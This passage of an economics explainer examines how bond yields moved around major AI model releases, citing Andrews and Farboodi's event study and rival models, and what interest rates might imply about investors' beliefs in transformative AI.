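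An economic boom might also make people want to save more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the objection that economic growth can take different forms. If AI makes familiar goods plentiful, an extra dollar will be worth less. But if it creates new goods, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to a person's life, an extra dollar could be worth more than it is today, and people would save for the treatment. Andrews and Farboodi report that Chow and colleagues accept, in an appendix, that real rates might stay flat or fall if growth comes from new kinds of goods.

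Interest rates also depend on who gets richer. If the people who hold safe bonds are mainly workers who expect AI to shrink their consumption by 0.5% a year, then with the values in the table they would accept a real interest rate of about zero, even in a booming economy. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of this kind, and its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%.

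With a premium that large, shareholders would want to borrow at the low rate and buy more shares, which would push the rate back up. The model must therefore include something that stops them, such as the risk of heavy losses or limits on how much they can borrow. The economist Scott Sumner doubts that such models make plausible assumptions about who would receive the income. Maresca had himself produced a model in which AI raised interest rates to as much as 16%. A newsletter from the media company Blockworks quotes his view that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities."

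AI can raise rates today even if nobody expects a transformation. Halperin mentions that Meta recently borrowed about $27 billion in a single bond issue, and thinks such borrowing to build data centres is probably already pushing rates up. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that weaker housing investment is offsetting this effect for now. A company may borrow billions because it expects to sell a lot of office software, so high rates wouldn't prove that investors expect AI to transform the economy.

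### Yields around new models

Because so many things affect the level of interest rates, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how rates changed around AI news. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Sixteen of those dates are in 2025.

Yields fell around model releases, whereas the simple argument implies that they would rise if releases made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. They fell by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that news had leaked, since outside testers sometimes get a model early. METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 a week before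 the public did.

The releases came so close together that many days fell within six weeks of several of them. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treated each day's change in yield as the sum of separate effects from every nearby release. They then had to check whether the declines could be due to chance, since inflation reports, bank failures and elections also moved bonds during those three years.

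The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each calendar year. It repeats the calculation 5,000 times to estimate how often random dates produce a change as large as the real one. The test assumes that the release dates are as good as random within each year. This assumption would be wrong if one company's release prompted its rivals to hurry out their own, or if companies timed releases around other events that move bond yields.

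The time-shift test avoids the first problem by leaving the release dates, and any clustering among them, as they are. It shifts the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days and checks whether the true alignment stands out from the shifted ones. The test assumes that daily changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop releases after 7 July 2025, which left 22 dates.

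They also divided the releases by how Metaculus's median date for a general AI system moved. It moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which they treat as good news about the speed of progress, and later around the time of 13. The table gives the p-value for each group, which is the probability of a change at least this extreme if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions hold. Each p-value is adjusted for testing bonds of many different lengths.

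| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All, time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AGI date moved earlier, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| AGI date moved earlier, time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AGI date moved later, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| AGI date moved later, time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for good-news releases over the shorter period and weaker over the longer one, which includes more unrelated news. Dropping any one release made little difference. Dropping two or three made the good-news result statistically insignificant in some cases but never reversed its direction.

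Metaculus's median is an imperfect measure of good news, because it can move for reasons that have little to do with AI's economic effects. But yields tended to fall most when the median moved furthest toward an earlier date. Over the shorter period, the rank correlation between the two changes was about 0.5 for ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.6 for ten-year TIPS. Over the longer period, it was no longer statistically significant.

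Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, object that windows of 31 and 61 days capture too much other news. They used three-day windows around 26 AI model releases, after correcting the release date of one Google model by seven weeks. They studied the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Four estimates of this rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points across the three-day windows, although all four had risen by about one percentage point or more since their lows in 2020 and 2021.

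The decline appears even in short windows, which supports Andrews and Farboodi, but the evidence isn't conclusive because only one of the four declines was significant at the 5% level. Over the same years, ten-year Treasury yields fell by an average of 1.3 basis points a day in the AI windows and by 1.0 in windows around Federal Reserve meetings, so yields did not fall only around AI news. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that AI releases caused this decade's rise in real rates.

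### What the falls might mean

In September 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* summarised an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper with the word "No". That version, based on model releases in 2023 and 2024, found that yields fell and interpreted this as a sign of lower expected growth or a lower probability of an extreme event. The 2026 version also found that yields fell, but it puts more emphasis on the fact that they move when new models appear than on the direction, and concludes that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously.

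Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the interest-rate equation to estimate how much beliefs would have had to change. After the average release, investors' expected interest rate for the period more than ten years away fell by 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. They found almost no sign that uncertainty explained this, which leaves γ*g* and δ. If expected growth accounts for all of the fall and γ is 2, investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.098/2, or 0.049 percentage points. If δ accounts for all of it, they lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. That outcome could be extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters, since either would make a bond worthless.

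These numbers become hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points during three years of rapid progress in AI, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. Unless news on other days kept raising that chance, investors must have put it at no less than 2.93% a year when ChatGPT appeared, which is about 45% over twenty years. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

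A change in δ can't be the whole explanation. If investors became less worried that money would be worthless in 2045, an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS bond due that year should gain value in the same proportion. Around the releases, long-term Treasury bonds gained more than TIPS, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation in the long run.

Other economists have proposed explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without lowering expected growth. In Maresca's model, AI moves wealth towards shareholders, and the people who hold safe bonds expect to consume less. Andrews and Farboodi also describe a model by Ricardo Caballero (2026) in which the gains go mainly to rich households. Since the rich save a larger share of what they have, these gains add to the supply of savings, which lowers interest rates and helps keep share prices high. Bondholders don't have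 to become poorer in this model, so the same fall in yields could accompany widespread prosperity.

Both explanations would be more convincing if share prices had risen around the good-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around the releases than around random dates. Shares are volatile enough to hide a modest effect, but there is no clear sign of the gains that are supposed to have lowered yields.

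Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron (2026) suggest that AI makes government debt safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax. Investors would then accept a lower yield on Treasury bonds whatever they thought about their own futures. But the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the releases, even for the five-year period over which bond yields fell. Halperin, whom Sumner quotes, also objects that faster growth would raise interest rates. The government has to replace its debt about every six years, so it would soon be paying more to borrow.

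Daniel Björkegren (2026), building on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's work, compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, so that more people anticipate higher consumption and see less need to save. That would fit Maresca's account, but the difference could also come from other events around the time of the open releases. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample included only closed models. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less significant.

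None of these theories explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi answer that the bad news wasn't really bad. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. Its probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the others. This evidence is only suggestive, because the probability had passed 95% by late 2023 and had little room to rise.

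Corporate investment in AI seems to point the opposite way. Andrews and Farboodi cite Jessica and Jonathan Wachter (2026), who argue that the large sums American technology companies are spending on it imply high expected growth, though with great uncertainty. Those companies may be more optimistic than buyers of government bonds.

### From a yield to a probability

Even if the simplest theory were right and AI could only raise interest rates, an analyst would need to know what the yield would have been without it. Let *r* be the actual 30-year real yield, *r*₀ the yield that bonds would have if nobody expected transformative AI, and *p* the probability that AI makes a dollar worthless within 30 years. Then

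1 − *p* = ((1 + *r*₀)/(1 + *r*))³⁰.

For the 2.75% that Halperin reported, this gives:

| 30-year real yield if nobody expected transformative AI | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| 2.75% | 0% |
| 2.25% | 14% |
| 1.75% | 25% |
| 1.25% | 36% |

Nobody can observe *r*₀. Christensen and Rudebusch call this decade's rise in the natural rate a puzzle, so it is hard to say how much of today's yield is due to AI. An error of one percentage point in *r*₀ can change the formula's result from 0% to 25%. If Maresca or Caballero is right, AI may have lowered the yield, and the formula would then give a negative number even if investors thought a transformation likely.

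The movements around releases are reasonable evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but they don't solve this problem. A fall of ten basis points could mean that investors expect slower growth, less danger, more inequality or more saving by the rich. Those possibilities imply different changes in the probability of transformative AI, some in opposite directions.

The bond's payment at maturity in 2056 won't show which reading was right, because it will be the same whether or not AI transforms the economy. A binary contract on AI may have few traders and badly written rules, but it pays one side or the other according to what happened.

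Yields can still rule out some extreme beliefs. If investors generally thought there was a 50% chance that AI would make money worthless within ten years, the standard theory implies that ten-year real yields would be about seven percentage points higher than otherwise. Real yields have not risen nearly that much, so investors either don't hold that belief or expect AI to affect their savings in a way the standard theory leaves out.
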